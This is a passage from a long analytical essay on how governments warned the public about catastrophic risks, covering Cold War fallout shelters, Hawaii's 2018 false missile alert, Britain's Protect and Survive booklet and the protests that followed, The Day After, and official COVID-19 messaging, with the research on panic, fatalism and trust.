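Much of the trouble with home shelters was over neighbours. A man in suburban Chicago told *Time* that he would mount a machine gun at the hatch to keep them out, and clergymen and civil defence directors argued in public about whether that was right. Kennedy came to regret raising the subject. Officials did not set much of an example either. Only one member of Kennedy's cabinet had a shelter at home, while the government was secretly building a large one for Congress beside a hotel in West Virginia.

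The low numbers do not necessarily show defensive avoidance. A household could reasonably have decided against a shelter after weighing the cost, the chance of living in a blast zone and what the world would be like afterwards. Some experts at the time did see avoidance, and Ghamari-Tabrizi describes their belief that people worried about the bomb but refused to think about it.

### How the information fed doubt

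To persuade people to build shelters, the government had to explain fallout to them. Heibel argues that people then applied what they had learned to the government's ongoing open-air nuclear weapons tests. Public objection to the tests was negligible in the early 1950s but loud by the early 1960s. *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) lists the heavy official emphasis on civil defence among the things that contributed to Americans' nuclear anxiety.

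It is hard to tell how much of the change came from official leaflets. Newspapers covered the sick Japanese fishermen, and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), in which fallout kills everyone on Earth, was a bestseller. Heibel relies largely on government records and newspapers from around Chicago, which can show doubt growing alongside the shelter programme but can't separate the effect of the leaflets from that of the news and fiction. Still, the leaflets plainly failed to make people comfortable with nuclear weapons, which was their purpose according to Oakes.

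In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The ban reduced fallout from testing, which no household could have done. Interest in shelters then faded along with the fear of fallout.

### The Hawaii alert of 2018

Few Americans in 2018 remembered missile drills. North Korea had been testing missiles and threatening the United States when, at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January, phones across Hawaii displayed an official alert. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to "SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER" and stated that this was not a drill.

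Hawaii's 2018 missile alert was meant to be a drill. According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), the Federal Communications Commission's testimony to the US Senate, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistook the exercise for a real attack. Nobody else had to approve the message, and the agency's checklist had no procedure for retracting it. Officials posted a correction on social media after 13 minutes but took 38 minutes to send one to phones. A real missile would have landed after 12 to 15 minutes.

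Television carried fuller instructions than the phone message, which had no room for them. The broadcast instructions were for viewers to keep away from windows and for drivers to pull over and get into a building or lie on the floor (Fortune, 2018), which is close to the advice of 1951.

Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, analysed media interviews with 207 people who had received the warning. They counted 136 as taking protective action, but that included people who texted their relatives. Only about a third described trying to take shelter. Eighteen said they had not known what to do, and 16 did nothing, seven of them because they thought nothing could be done. Journalists chose the interviewees, so these proportions are rough.

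Other researchers reached similar conclusions. In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed volunteers recruited through social media and email. Most had looked for confirmation instead of sheltering immediately, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. The alert was false, so they were right to check, but in a real attack the search could have used up most of the time they had. Two days after the alert, Jennifer Trivedi of the University of Delaware began interviewing people in Hawaii and found them more confused than panicked. They had not known whether to fetch their children from school or whether public fallout shelters still existed.

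Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) sorted 14,530 Twitter posts by theme in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. During the alert, people mostly passed on the news, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. After the correction, they also blamed the authorities, doubted future alerts and complained that they had not known how to act. "What shelter is there for a missile?" one asked. But that post begins by asking readers to imagine waking up to the alert, so its author may not have been in Hawaii. The researchers searched by keyword rather than location, and did not report how many posts fell under each theme.

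Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver followed the same accounts before and after the alert, which allows a better comparison. UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes their analysis of 1.2 million posts by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after. Anxiety in the posts rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the all-clear, or about 9% in all, and for some people it stayed high for at least two days. It lasted longest among those who had seemed least anxious beforehand, according to the British Psychological Society. The study measured anxiety by the kinds of words people used, so it may miss much of what they felt.

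Some people did prepare more after the alert. Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019), in *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*, surveyed 209 adults on Oahu. Those whom the alert had made more anxious were more likely to make and practise an emergency plan. The survey used a convenience sample and asked people to recall how prepared they had been, so it is only weak evidence that anxiety caused the planning.

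### What overselling does to trust

A single warhead was the most likely threat to Hawaii, and going indoors is good advice for most people outside the centre of such a blast. The alert told people to "seek immediate shelter" but did not explain why this would help, and many had only heard such advice as a joke. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, frightening messages were more effective when they stated that the recommended action works.

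People still mock civil defence advice. In 1982 T. K. Jones, a senior Pentagon official, said that people could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, and that with enough shovels "everybody's going to make it." Three feet of earth does stop most fallout radiation, but the claim that everybody would survive was absurd, and that is the part people remember. When federal planners advised sheltering indoors from a terrorist's nuclear bomb in 2010, a writer in *The Atlantic* compared the advice to "Duck and cover." In 2022 New York City released a video about surviving a nuclear attack, and *The New York Times* called it "bizarre".

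Sheltering is far more useful against one bomb than against thousands, so people now take some good advice less seriously because it resembles earlier false promises. That is probably the main harm in presenting a small benefit as enough. People who learn that the promise was false have little reason to keep believing the part that was true, and later officials must first overcome the ridicule.

The evidence for this is circumstantial. Nobody measured trust in civil defence before and after the public learned about fallout, and Americans lost faith in their government over the same decades for many other reasons. The 1961 booklet candidly admitted that millions would die and still got a lukewarm reception, though by then the government had been overpromising for a decade and was asking families to pay for their own shelters. In Hawaii, where researchers did ask about trust, people said they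 would be less likely to believe a future missile warning than a tsunami warning. Tsunamis do hit Hawaii, and people there know they can escape them by walking uphill.

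## Protect and Survive, The Day After and the protests of the 1980s

Between 1974 and 1976 the British government also prepared a campaign on surviving nuclear war, called Protect and Survive, but planned to hold it back until an attack looked likely. It consisted of twenty short films, radio recordings and a booklet. Broadcasters would have shown the films in stages as a crisis grew worse, and households would have received the booklet in the later stages. Civil servants tried not to frighten people more than they had to. After the government's publicity office objected that a section headed "Deaths" would worry readers, they removed the heading but kept the instructions for dealing with bodies under "Casualties".

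### How the booklet became public

In January 1980, weeks after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, *The Times* ran a series of articles on the poor state of British civil defence and printed a picture of the cover of *Protect and Survive*. MPs asked why the public could not see the booklet. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, replied that the government had printed 2,250 copies and given most of them to departments, councils, chief constables and fire chiefs. Five days later Leon Brittan, another Home Office minister, told the Commons that there was no mystery about it. He said officials had written the booklet for a time when war seemed imminent and thought it would have "the greatest impact if distributed then" (Hansard, 1980).

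This reasoning has some merit. People who learn how to turn a cupboard into a shelter when there is no crisis will mostly have forgotten by the time they need to know, and a family that gets the booklet during a crisis will read it carefully. But the plan allowed only 72 hours for the whole country to read the advice, buy two weeks' food and fortify a room. Robert Banks, the Conservative MP who had called the debate, asked his colleagues to imagine what that would look like. He too opposed releasing the booklet, but he wanted the government to sell more realistic advice in post offices and libraries, early enough for people to use it.

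The Home Office had received more than 200 letters about civil defence in seven weeks. In May 1980 it put a revised booklet on sale for 50 pence, and people had bought more than 80,000 copies by the summer of 1981.

### What the Home Office told people to do

The Home Office's *Protect and Survive* (1980) is franker than its reputation suggests. Its opening pages say that heat and blast can kill people up to five miles from an explosion and that no part of the country is safe. The rest is almost entirely about fallout.

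*Protect and Survive* told people to stay at home, because a council elsewhere would not feed or house them and their own council might give their empty house to somebody else. It advised them to choose a room far from the roof and outside walls, block its windows, and thicken its walls with bricks, boxes of earth or furniture. Inside it they should build an "inner refuge", such as a lean-to of doors taken from upstairs rooms and weighed down with bags of sand, books or clothing. The family would spend at least the first 48 hours after an attack in the refuge and perhaps fourteen days in the room.

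The supplies for those fourteen days included tinned food, a tin opener, a portable radio, buckets for a lavatory, a clock, a calendar and some toys. Each person needed three and a half gallons of drinking water, at two pints a day, and ideally as much again for washing. Drinking and washing water for a family of four came to 28 gallons, which weighs about as much as two adults. If somebody died, the others should put the body in another room, cover it and label it. If the radio gave no instructions within five days, they should bury the body as soon as it was safe to go out. After the all-clear, they could "resume normal activities".

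The timings were physically sound. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after 49 hours it is at about a hundredth of its one-hour level, and after two weeks at about a thousandth. A family in an undamaged brick house could have greatly reduced its dose by following the instructions. The Home Office admitted that bungalows would give little protection and told people in caravans to ask their council for advice.

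Protection from fallout was no use to anyone whose house had burned or fallen down. Robin Cook, a Labour MP, pointed out in the Commons debate that Protect and Survive offered city dwellers almost nothing against blast and fire. For them, the advice to stay at home may have been worse than none. In 1981 Sid Butler, deputy director of the Home Office's own Scientific Advisory Branch, compared staying put with scattering under three patterns of attack, and found that more people survived the immediate effects in all three if they scattered. In an attack mainly on civilian targets, about 12 million more people would have died if everyone had strictly obeyed the booklet. Butler counted only immediate survivors, and many who fled might have died later of hunger or radiation. Still, there was a more serious objection to the booklet than how silly the doors and sandbags looked, because a household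 could have lost its best chance of survival by trusting the government.

### Protest and Survive

The historian E. P. Thompson turned the booklet's title against it in *Protest and Survive* (1980), a pamphlet for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) and the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation. He was replying to a letter in *The Times* from Michael Howard, professor of the history of war at Oxford. In December 1979 NATO had decided to station American nuclear-armed cruise missiles in Britain and other western European countries. Howard thought the Soviet Union might well strike the British bases first, in a limited attack. He thought the attack would also cause so much "political turbulence" that nobody would believe Britain's threat to fire back. In his view, civil defence that protected a large part of the population would keep the threat believable, and without it the British deterrent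 was "an expensive bluff".

Thompson concluded from this that the point of civil defence was to keep survivors quiet long enough to fight the next round. Guy Oakes later used archival evidence to make a similar argument about American civil defence, whereas Howard had put much of the case in a letter to the editor. Thompson was a little unfair to Howard, who also wanted to give people "the greatest possible degree of protection". But Brittan, too, told the Commons that adequate civil preparations were essential to the credibility of the deterrent.

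Thompson's pamphlet is best remembered for its mockery. He printed a picture of a household in its refuge, captioned "The Nuclear Family", and imagined thousands like it listening to the radio as they were "burned, crushed or suffocated to death". But he did not claim that shelter was useless. He cited a calculation by two Conservative MPs that effective measures could cut British deaths from about 35 million to 20 million, a difference he granted was substantial. He objected that the government had no plans for measures on that scale, and that survivors would come out to contaminated food, blocked roads and ruined hospitals.

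Thompson warned readers of the danger and asked them to act collectively, rather than advising them on survival as the government had. His pamphlet included an appeal to free Europe of nuclear weapons "from Poland to Portugal", which asked Moscow to stop making its new SS-20 missiles and Washington not to deploy cruise missiles. It ended with a form for readers to sign and post, with a space for a donation.

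### The growth of the protest

CND, founded in the 1950s, had shrunk to a small organisation by the late 1970s. Kate Hudson, a vice-president of CND and formerly its general secretary, gives its national membership as 4,267 in 1979 and 90,000 in 1984. Julian Lewis, a Conservative who campaigned against CND, had reason to give a lower figure, but his *Amnesia over CND Membership* (1997) put the peak at 110,000. Both figures imply that national membership grew more than twentyfold in about five years.

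Hudson also counts 250,000 local members of CND, whereas Lewis objects to counting affiliated groups at all. CND put the crowd in Hyde Park on 22 October 1983 at 400,000, the LSE gives about 300,000, and Lewis cites an aerial survey that found fewer than 100,000.

Local councils had to help run civil defence, so they could obstruct it. Many Labour-controlled councils refused to take part in Hard Rock, a national exercise planned for the autumn of 1982, and the government called it off. New regulations in 1983 obliged councils to draw up plans, but some still did nothing on principle and others said they lacked the money, according to *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, a history by Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies bunkers. Also in 1983, the British Medical Association concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb. The Home Office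 had warned families that they might have to nurse the injured "for some days, without medical help", but the BMA's conclusion implied that the wait could be longer.

### The booklet or the missiles

The government's opponents found *Protect and Survive* so useful that they sold copies of it themselves. In October 1980, more than 80,000 people marched in London under the slogan "Protest and Survive". The socialist writer Chris Harman (1980) reported that month that the anti-nuclear movement had suddenly revived over the summer, just after the booklet went on sale. CND later published the pamphlet *Civil Defence: The Cruellest Confidence Trick* (Bolsover, 1982).

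Harman credited the revival chiefly to Thompson's speeches and articles against the cruise missile, so that timing is weaker evidence of the booklet's influence than it looks. People were also already afraid by April 1980, before they could buy the booklet, when more than 40% of those polled thought a nuclear war likely within ten years.

The later growth is even harder to attribute to the booklet. CND estimated that it had 20,000 members in 1981, so about four-fifths of the increase came after that, when the booklet was no longer news. The first cruise missiles reached Greenham Common, an airbase in Berkshire, in November 1983. Penner (1984) reported from CND's conference the following month that the organisation was gaining 1,000 members a week.

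Elsewhere in Europe, about 250,000 people marched in Bonn and hundreds of thousands in Rome in the autumn of 1981, although none of them had received Protect and Survive. West Germany and Italy were due to take the new missiles. Finland was not, yet 80,000 people marched in Helsinki, so fear of a war between the superpowers must have brought out many people regardless of where the missiles would go.

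The missiles and the general fear of war therefore probably account for most of the protest, although membership totals can't show why any one person joined. Without the booklet, Britain would still have had a large movement, as West Germany did. The booklet helped the movement start early and gave it a slogan and a joke, and it may have made people doubt other things the government said about nuclear weapons.

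The missiles also gave protesters a specific target. Individuals had no realistic way to prevent nuclear war in general, but they could campaign to keep particular missiles out of a particular base. That was a decision identifiable people had to make by a known date. The booklet offered no such target, but it helped persuade readers that they couldn't protect themselves at home, which left political action as their only option.

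More than twenty years later, when MPs were discussing what to tell the public about terrorist attacks, Lewis complained of repeated references to the "disastrous decision" to publish Protect and Survive. He thought the comparison was bad because terrorists would have few weapons and good advice could save many more of the people at risk.

### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, about a week after cruise missiles began to arrive in Britain, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*. The film follows people in and around Kansas City before, during and after a nuclear war. It shows them burned, sick and short of food, and offers viewers no way to protect themselves and no political remedy. Overpeck (2012) describes weeks of media coverage and greater public involvement in the debate over nuclear policy.

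Psychologists and pollsters knew in advance when *The Day After* would air, so they could question people before and after it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They asked, among other things, how much nuclear war was on people's minds and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. The researchers could not decide who watched, so they had to compare viewers with people who had chosen not to watch.

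After the broadcast of *The Day After*, viewers and non-viewers alike thought more about nuclear war, felt more hopeless about it and had less desire to survive one, according to a review of the research by the social psychologist Susan Fiske. Non-viewers had still seen the magazine covers and heard their colleagues talking. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) attributes the change mostly to this coverage rather than to the film itself.

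Fiske's review drew on more than a dozen studies of the film, by several teams, and many of them were unpublished.

| What researchers asked about | What they found after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| Surviving a nuclear war | More pessimism about one's own survival, shelters, medical care and food |
| Worry | More in some studies, especially among less educated viewers, for at least two weeks |
| Thinking about the subject | More, but the effect faded after several weeks |
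| Arms control and defence spending | No change |
| Whether one's own political action could help | No change |
| Action | No flood of letters or calls to the White House, Congress or newspapers, but more calls to anti-nuclear groups, mainly for information |

Kim Witte's model of fear appeals predicts that viewers offered no remedy will avoid the subject or dismiss it. But in the short term, people who saw *The Day After* were far less likely to say that they put nuclear war out of their minds. The film did not make them less willing to act, either. It frightened or depressed many of them for a few weeks, and then most of the effect wore off. This is some of the best evidence available on plain warnings that give people nothing to do, and it suggests that such warnings usually lead to neither panic nor action.

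But *The Day After* could do little to persuade its audience of what most Americans already believed. By the early 1980s, about 70% rated their own chances in a nuclear war as poor, and 77% wanted both superpowers to freeze their arsenals. A warning about a danger that most people had never considered might change their minds more, for better or worse.

*Scared stiff*, a 1986 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, criticized activists for their "bombing run" tactics, meaning talks that describe in detail what a bomb would do to the listeners' own town. It argued that these talks had numbed many people, and that campaigners should appeal to anger, love and hope and give people something to do. The studies of *The Day After* only partly support this. Hopelessness rose, and some viewers called the film numbing, but for a few weeks people thought more about nuclear war.

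### Why most people did nothing

Fiske begins with a friend who has cancer and a one-in-three chance of dying of it, then explains that the friend stands for the average American and the cancer for nuclear war. The friend believes she can't change the odds, seldom worries and goes on with her life. Some people call her brave and others say she is in denial.

She had reviewed more than fifty studies, mostly surveys of adults, going back to 1945. In Pittsburgh people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetime at about one in three, and in Chicago at one in two. Most expected to die if one happened. Yet the typical person worried little and did nothing about it, not even sign a petition.

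Many psychologists of the time explained this as defensive avoidance, under names such as "psychic numbing", but Fiske was more cautious. Few people do anything about any political issue beyond voting, and there was no evidence that most people expected their actions to affect this one. If they expected no effect and were right, staying calm and doing nothing was not irrational. She thought psychologists who campaigned against nuclear weapons tended to assume that everybody else shared their alarm and must be suppressing it. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a later version of the review, she repeated the warning and also cautioned against insisting that nuclear war should be different from other political issues.

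Fiske's argument is persuasive as far as it goes, but surveys are poor at detecting avoidance, because someone who has succeeded in not thinking about a danger will truthfully report that it doesn't worry them much. The survey results fit her explanation at least as well as the rival one, and hers needs fewer assumptions about what people are hiding.

### Political efficacy

The minority who acted differed from everyone else mainly in what they believed action could achieve. Psychologists call this political efficacy, the belief that one can take part in politics and that doing so makes a difference. It includes the external efficacy described earlier. Fiske drew on Tyler and McGraw's 1983 work to compare anti-nuclear activists with survivalists, who stored food and built shelters.

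| Group | Can citizens help prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Americans | Probably not | No |
| Anti-nuclear activists | Yes | No |
| Survivalists | No | Yes |

Survivalists believed that people could survive a nuclear war but not prevent one, and activists believed the opposite. Survivalists thought war was coming but were not very worried about it, presumably because they expected to live through it. Activists thought about nuclear war often, sometimes for several minutes a day, and pictured it in detail. Their opinions did not differ much from the majority's. Most Americans also supported a nuclear freeze but did not think they could bring one about.

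Wolf, Gregory and Stephan tested the idea more formally in 1986, using protection motivation theory to study whether people intended to do something to prevent nuclear war. By Fiske's account, intentions were highest among people who thought such a war both terrible and likely. They were also higher among those who felt capable of political action and thought that it worked. Studies of radon or smoking use the same four beliefs, but they ask about personal actions, such as installing a ventilation fan, rather than political ones, such as writing to Congress. The theory therefore seems to apply to a danger that a person can't escape alone, provided that a group can do something about it.

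*The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of 67 women and 49 men, also found that belief in citizens' efforts helped predict activism, as did people's emotions and ways of coping. The participants were better educated than most Americans.

None of this shows that raising people's political efficacy would make them activists. People may come to believe in political action because they have taken part in it. Anti-nuclear activists also tended to be active on other issues, to feel in control of their lives in general, and to have friends and relatives who approved of their activism, none of which a leaflet can supply. Wolf, Gregory and Stephan also measured only intentions.

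Fiske advised campaigners to pair frightening messages with an action that ordinary people can manage and believe will work. Thompson's pamphlet did this and *The Day After* did not, but the messages may not explain the difference in what followed. Thompson's readers had chosen to buy a political pamphlet, while the film reached a mass audience, many of whom had never been interested in arms control.

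It is hard to say whether the activists were right. They failed to keep the missiles out. The Conservatives won the 1983 election comfortably, and the deployment began on schedule that November. Then in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned the whole class of weapon, and by 1991 the cruise missiles had left Greenham Common. Hudson calls this a triumph for popular protest. Supporters of the deployment can reply that Moscow agreed to give up its own missiles only because there were American ones to trade for them. Both could be partly true. Fiske, writing before the treaty, thought nobody really knew whether citizens' action would help to prevent a nuclear war.

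## COVID-19 and the fear of causing panic

Ordinary people can do a good deal to protect themselves in a pandemic, unlike in a nuclear war. There was no vaccine against COVID-19 in early 2020, but anyone able to stay away from other people could greatly lower their own chance of catching it. These precautions could also shrink the outbreak if enough people took them. For example, if each infected person would normally infect three others and everyone cuts their contacts by 70%, each infects only 0.9 on average.

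Governments could do things that households couldn't, such as closing workplaces, paying people to stay at home and buying vaccines. But most of their early measures worked only if millions of people changed their behavior, so officials had a strong practical reason to be frank about the danger. Some leaders played it down instead, and the best-known excuse was that a blunt warning would cause panic.

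### What the outbreak manuals recommend

Health agencies had rules for communicating about outbreaks long before 2020. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidelines in 2005 because bad communication had delayed the control of outbreaks and damaged public trust in officials. The guidelines cover building trust, announcing early, transparency, dealing with the public, and planning. WHO noted that what officials decide to say depends on how much they trust the public to tolerate incomplete and sometimes alarming information.

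The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) teaches six principles in its Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication manual: be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first matters because people often keep preferring the source they heard from first, and being right includes acknowledging what nobody knows yet. The principles have spread widely, and the Ethiopian Ministry of Health's *Principles of Risk Communication* repeats them almost word for word.

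The fifth principle, promoting action, matters most for dangers that individuals cannot reduce. According to the manual, as reproduced in ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, giving people meaningful things to do calms anxiety, helps restore order and gives back a sense of control. These benefits concern how people feel and behave, not whether the action lowers anyone's risk. The distinction hardly matters in an outbreak, because most of what officials recommend has these benefits and also lowers risk.

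A checklist in the CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communications (CERC)* says that people who are not in immediate danger will still imagine themselves following the advice, which it calls "vicarious rehearsal", and that they may need substitute actions. Someone 500 miles from an outbreak who hears that patients are taking a scarce drug might ask for it, so it makes sense to suggest something else to do, such as checking on an elderly neighbour. But where no household can protect itself, everyone needs a substitute, and an official who followed the checklist mechanically could recommend something useless. WHO's advice in *Emergencies* (2018) is safer, because it tells officials to explain what people can do to protect themselves and their communities.

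Even in the pandemic, officials did not start by promoting the action that helped most. When the British government launched a handwashing campaign on 4 March 2020, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, called regular handwashing "the single most important thing that an individual can do". That July the government's scientific advisers accepted an estimate that good hand hygiene might reduce acute respiratory infections by 16%. This is a useful reduction, but the virus also spread through the air, so people could follow the advice and still catch it in a crowded pub. According to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*, the public inquiry into the pandemic later called the initial guidance on preventing infection "flawed" because it focused on contact and neglected airborne spread. This was probably an honest mistake, since many scientists underrated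 airborne spread at the time.

### Leaders who played down the virus

On 7 February 2020 President Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the virus travelled through the air. Bloomberg News' *Trump told Woodward he intentionally downplayed virus risks* (2020) recounts that Trump was publicly saying it was no worse than seasonal flu and would soon go away. On 19 March he explained to Woodward, "I still like playing it down, because I don't want to create a panic." Americans learned of this only in September, when news outlets obtained the recordings and Woodward's book.

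The White House press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, answered that the president had never downplayed the virus and "was expressing calm". PolitiFact compared this defence with the recording. Tamara Keith (2020), who covered the White House for National Public Radio, doubted that Trump was trying to avoid alarming people, because he had spent the previous four years sounding alarms on other subjects. Trump was also running for re-election and had reason to fear what bad news would do to the stock market. An official who says he is trying to prevent panic may be protecting his own interests, and outsiders usually can't tell whether he is.

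Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, gave false reassurance with a different motive. Hallett (2025), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, presumed in its report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that he wanted to keep people's spirits up. On 3 March 2020, the day before the handwashing campaign began, he told reporters he had shaken hands with everybody at a hospital where he thought there were coronavirus patients. On 19 March he said Britain could "turn the tide within the next 12 weeks". Infections had fallen a long way twelve weeks later, but the government expected further waves, and the last legal restrictions in England ended 101 weeks after he spoke.

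Boris Johnson was publicly overoptimistic twice more in 2020. In July he hoped for a more significant return to normality "possibly in time for Christmas", although his director of communications, Lee Cain, thought that overconfidence could erode public trust. On 16 December he was still assuring people that three households could meet on Christmas Day, but three days later he announced new restrictions for the worst-hit areas. Heather Hallett, who chaired the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, judged that his optimism risked damaging trust and compliance in later lockdowns. She similarly criticised the Scottish government because Nicola Sturgeon, the first minister, had said in June 2020 that Scotland was "not far away" from eliminating the virus. Ministers in Wales and Northern Ireland were gloomier. Mark Drakeford, the first minister of Wales, told people in July that the pandemic would not be over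 by Christmas.

Hallett praised the Welsh and Northern Irish messages for setting the right expectations, but she did not show that they made people trust their governments more or follow the rules better. A comparison of the four nations would be hard to interpret because their rules and politics also differed.

The Inquiry's best-known number doesn't settle the matter either, because it estimates the harm done by acting late, not by cheerful speeches. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* states that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. That estimate comes from modelling, and UnHerd (2025) published a critic's complaint that Hallett had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced deaths.

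The two may be connected, though. The Inquiry found that ministers failed to recognise the threat partly because the Department of Health and Social Care had given them misleading assurances, and because so many people believed that Britain was well prepared. False reassurance had misled the people with the power to act, who are the worst people to mislead about a danger that only institutions can reduce.

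### Whether warnings cause panic

People who fear panic seldom say what they mean by it. Enrico Quarantelli, a sociologist who co-founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, defined it narrowly in *The Nature and Conditions of Panic* (1954) as fear so strong that people lose control of themselves and flee, without thinking of others or whether running makes sense. By this definition, a woman who grabs her baby and runs out of a burning house is terrified but not panicking.

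Quarantelli thought panic flight was uncommon and happened only when people felt powerless and alone and believed they might be trapped, but still saw a way out that could close. People who are sure there is no way out, such as miners behind a rockfall, don't stampede. If he was right, a warning about human extinction is unlikely to cause panic, since there would be no exit to rush for. It might cause despair, but officials would have to plan for that quite differently.

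Half a century of later fieldwork mostly supported him. Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, reviewed it in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and concluded that people in floods, earthquakes and fires rarely lose control. They look for their families, help strangers and generally stay polite, as most people did on the stairs of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001. Clarke and Caron Chess argued in *Elites and Panic* (2008) that officials' fear of panic can do harm by leading them to withhold information people need. Similarly, researchers who studied the false missile alert in Hawaii found far more confusion than panic.

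This research has two weaknesses as a guide to catastrophic risk. First, it comes mainly from sudden, local disasters, where undamaged places nearby can send help, and a danger that threatens everyone for years may affect people differently. Second, Quarantelli's definition of panic is so strict that panic is bound to be rare, and it leaves out some of what officials fear, such as a bank run, which does the same harm even if every customer is calm.

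The "panic buying" of March 2020 was a run on the shops. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) examines records of what British households bought in the days before lockdown. Demand for food staples and household supplies jumped, mostly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount bought per trip rose only a little, though newspapers had shown trolleys piled with lavatory paper.

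Shops can run out of toilet paper even when nobody buys more than one pack. In a town of 10,000 households that each buy a pack every four weeks, the shops sell 2,500 packs a week. If half the households buy a pack in the same week, demand doubles and the shelves empty. Most of these shoppers have good reason to stock up, since they expect to be stuck at home. Once the shelves begin to empty, buying early makes sense even for people who aren't worried about the virus.

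Still, warnings do have a downside here. The jump in demand was largest among wealthier households, and people who couldn't afford to buy ahead, or couldn't get to the shops until evening, found less left. But weeks of playing down the virus didn't prevent the rush, and people did much of their stocking up within a few days. Earlier advice to buy a little extra each week might have given the shops time to restock, though nobody tested this.

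### When a more frightening virus makes precautions seem pointless

There is better evidence for another worry, that a warning can persuade people that nothing they do will help. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain early in the pandemic. They randomly assigned participants to see a low expert estimate of how infectious the virus was, a high one, or, as a control, neither.

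Most participants had believed that the virus was much more infectious than experts thought, and the estimates partly corrected this. The more infectious people thought the virus was, the less willing they were to take precautions such as keeping away from others, which the researchers called the fatalism effect. Because they had assigned the estimates at random, they could show that the belief influenced people's willingness. However, they measured only what people said they would do.

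Their explanation is that you will probably catch a highly infectious virus anyway, so being careful helps you less. Some arithmetic shows when that is true. For example, someone might have ten risky meetings in a month and be able to cut them to five.

| Chance of infection at each meeting | Chance of infection after ten meetings | After five | Gain from cutting back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
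| 10% | 65% | 41% | 24 points |
| 50% | 99.9% | 97% | 3 points |

As the virus gets more infectious, the benefit of cutting back on contact first rises and then falls sharply. A person who sees little point in cutting back because they think infection is nearly certain is therefore reasoning correctly from a false belief, and an accurate figure would help them more than encouragement. If infection really were nearly certain, an accurate figure would not help, and a person acting alone would gain close to nothing. Catastrophic risks that individuals cannot reduce are all at that end of the table. Even if infection were nearly certain, a person might want to delay it until hospitals were less crowded or a vaccine was ready, a benefit the table doesn't count.

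In a second experiment, *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Hayes and Clerk, 2021) changed people's beliefs about control directly. Some Americans read a message arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to slow it might do more harm than good, while others read that such efforts worked and that people were facing the danger together. The first message increased fatalism and the second reduced it. People with more fatalistic beliefs were less inclined to support measures against the virus.

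Their definition of fatalism, the belief that one's own actions have little effect on important outcomes, includes what earlier sections called powerlessness. The optimistic message would reassure someone who felt powerless, because it described what others were doing. It's less clear that the message would affect someone who thought the outcome was fixed.

Fear does not reliably produce fatalism. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* found that people who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more fatalistic in Switzerland but not in Israel. A survey of Americans during the pandemic by Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues (2021), *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors*, points against the fatalism effect. People who thought their risk of infection was higher were more likely to avoid places such as shops and restaurants.

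These results conflict less than they seem. Bundorf and colleagues asked people about their own chance of infection, which they could lower by staying home, while Akesson and colleagues changed beliefs about the virus itself. Most survey respondents may also be near the middle of the table, where more danger makes care more worthwhile. But the survey was not an experiment, and cautious people may both overrate their risk and stay home. The fatalism effect is real enough to be a reason not to exaggerate, but it is a weak argument for hiding an accurate number.

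### Fear, confidence and obedience

In *Functional Fear Predicts Public Health Compliance*, Harper, Satchell and colleagues (2020) surveyed 324 people in Britain and found that fear of the virus predicted changes such as distancing and more handwashing, while political views did not. This suggests fear was useful in getting people to take precautions. But the sample was small, and other things that go with taking a danger seriously may explain the result.

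*Compliance Without Fear* (Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen, 2021) reports a much larger survey, of about 26,000 people in eight Western democracies during the first wave. It used Rogers's protection motivation theory and measured both threat and efficacy. People who felt able to follow the advice took more precautions, even when they did not feel very threatened. This agrees with the meta-analysis of COVID-19 studies mentioned earlier. Both results come mostly from surveys, though, and someone who has kept their distance for a month will naturally feel able to do it, so taking precautions may be part of the reason people felt capable.

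The finding is encouraging for anyone writing about a pandemic, who can give clear instructions without addressing the fear separately. It doesn't easily apply to dangers for which nobody can give such instructions.

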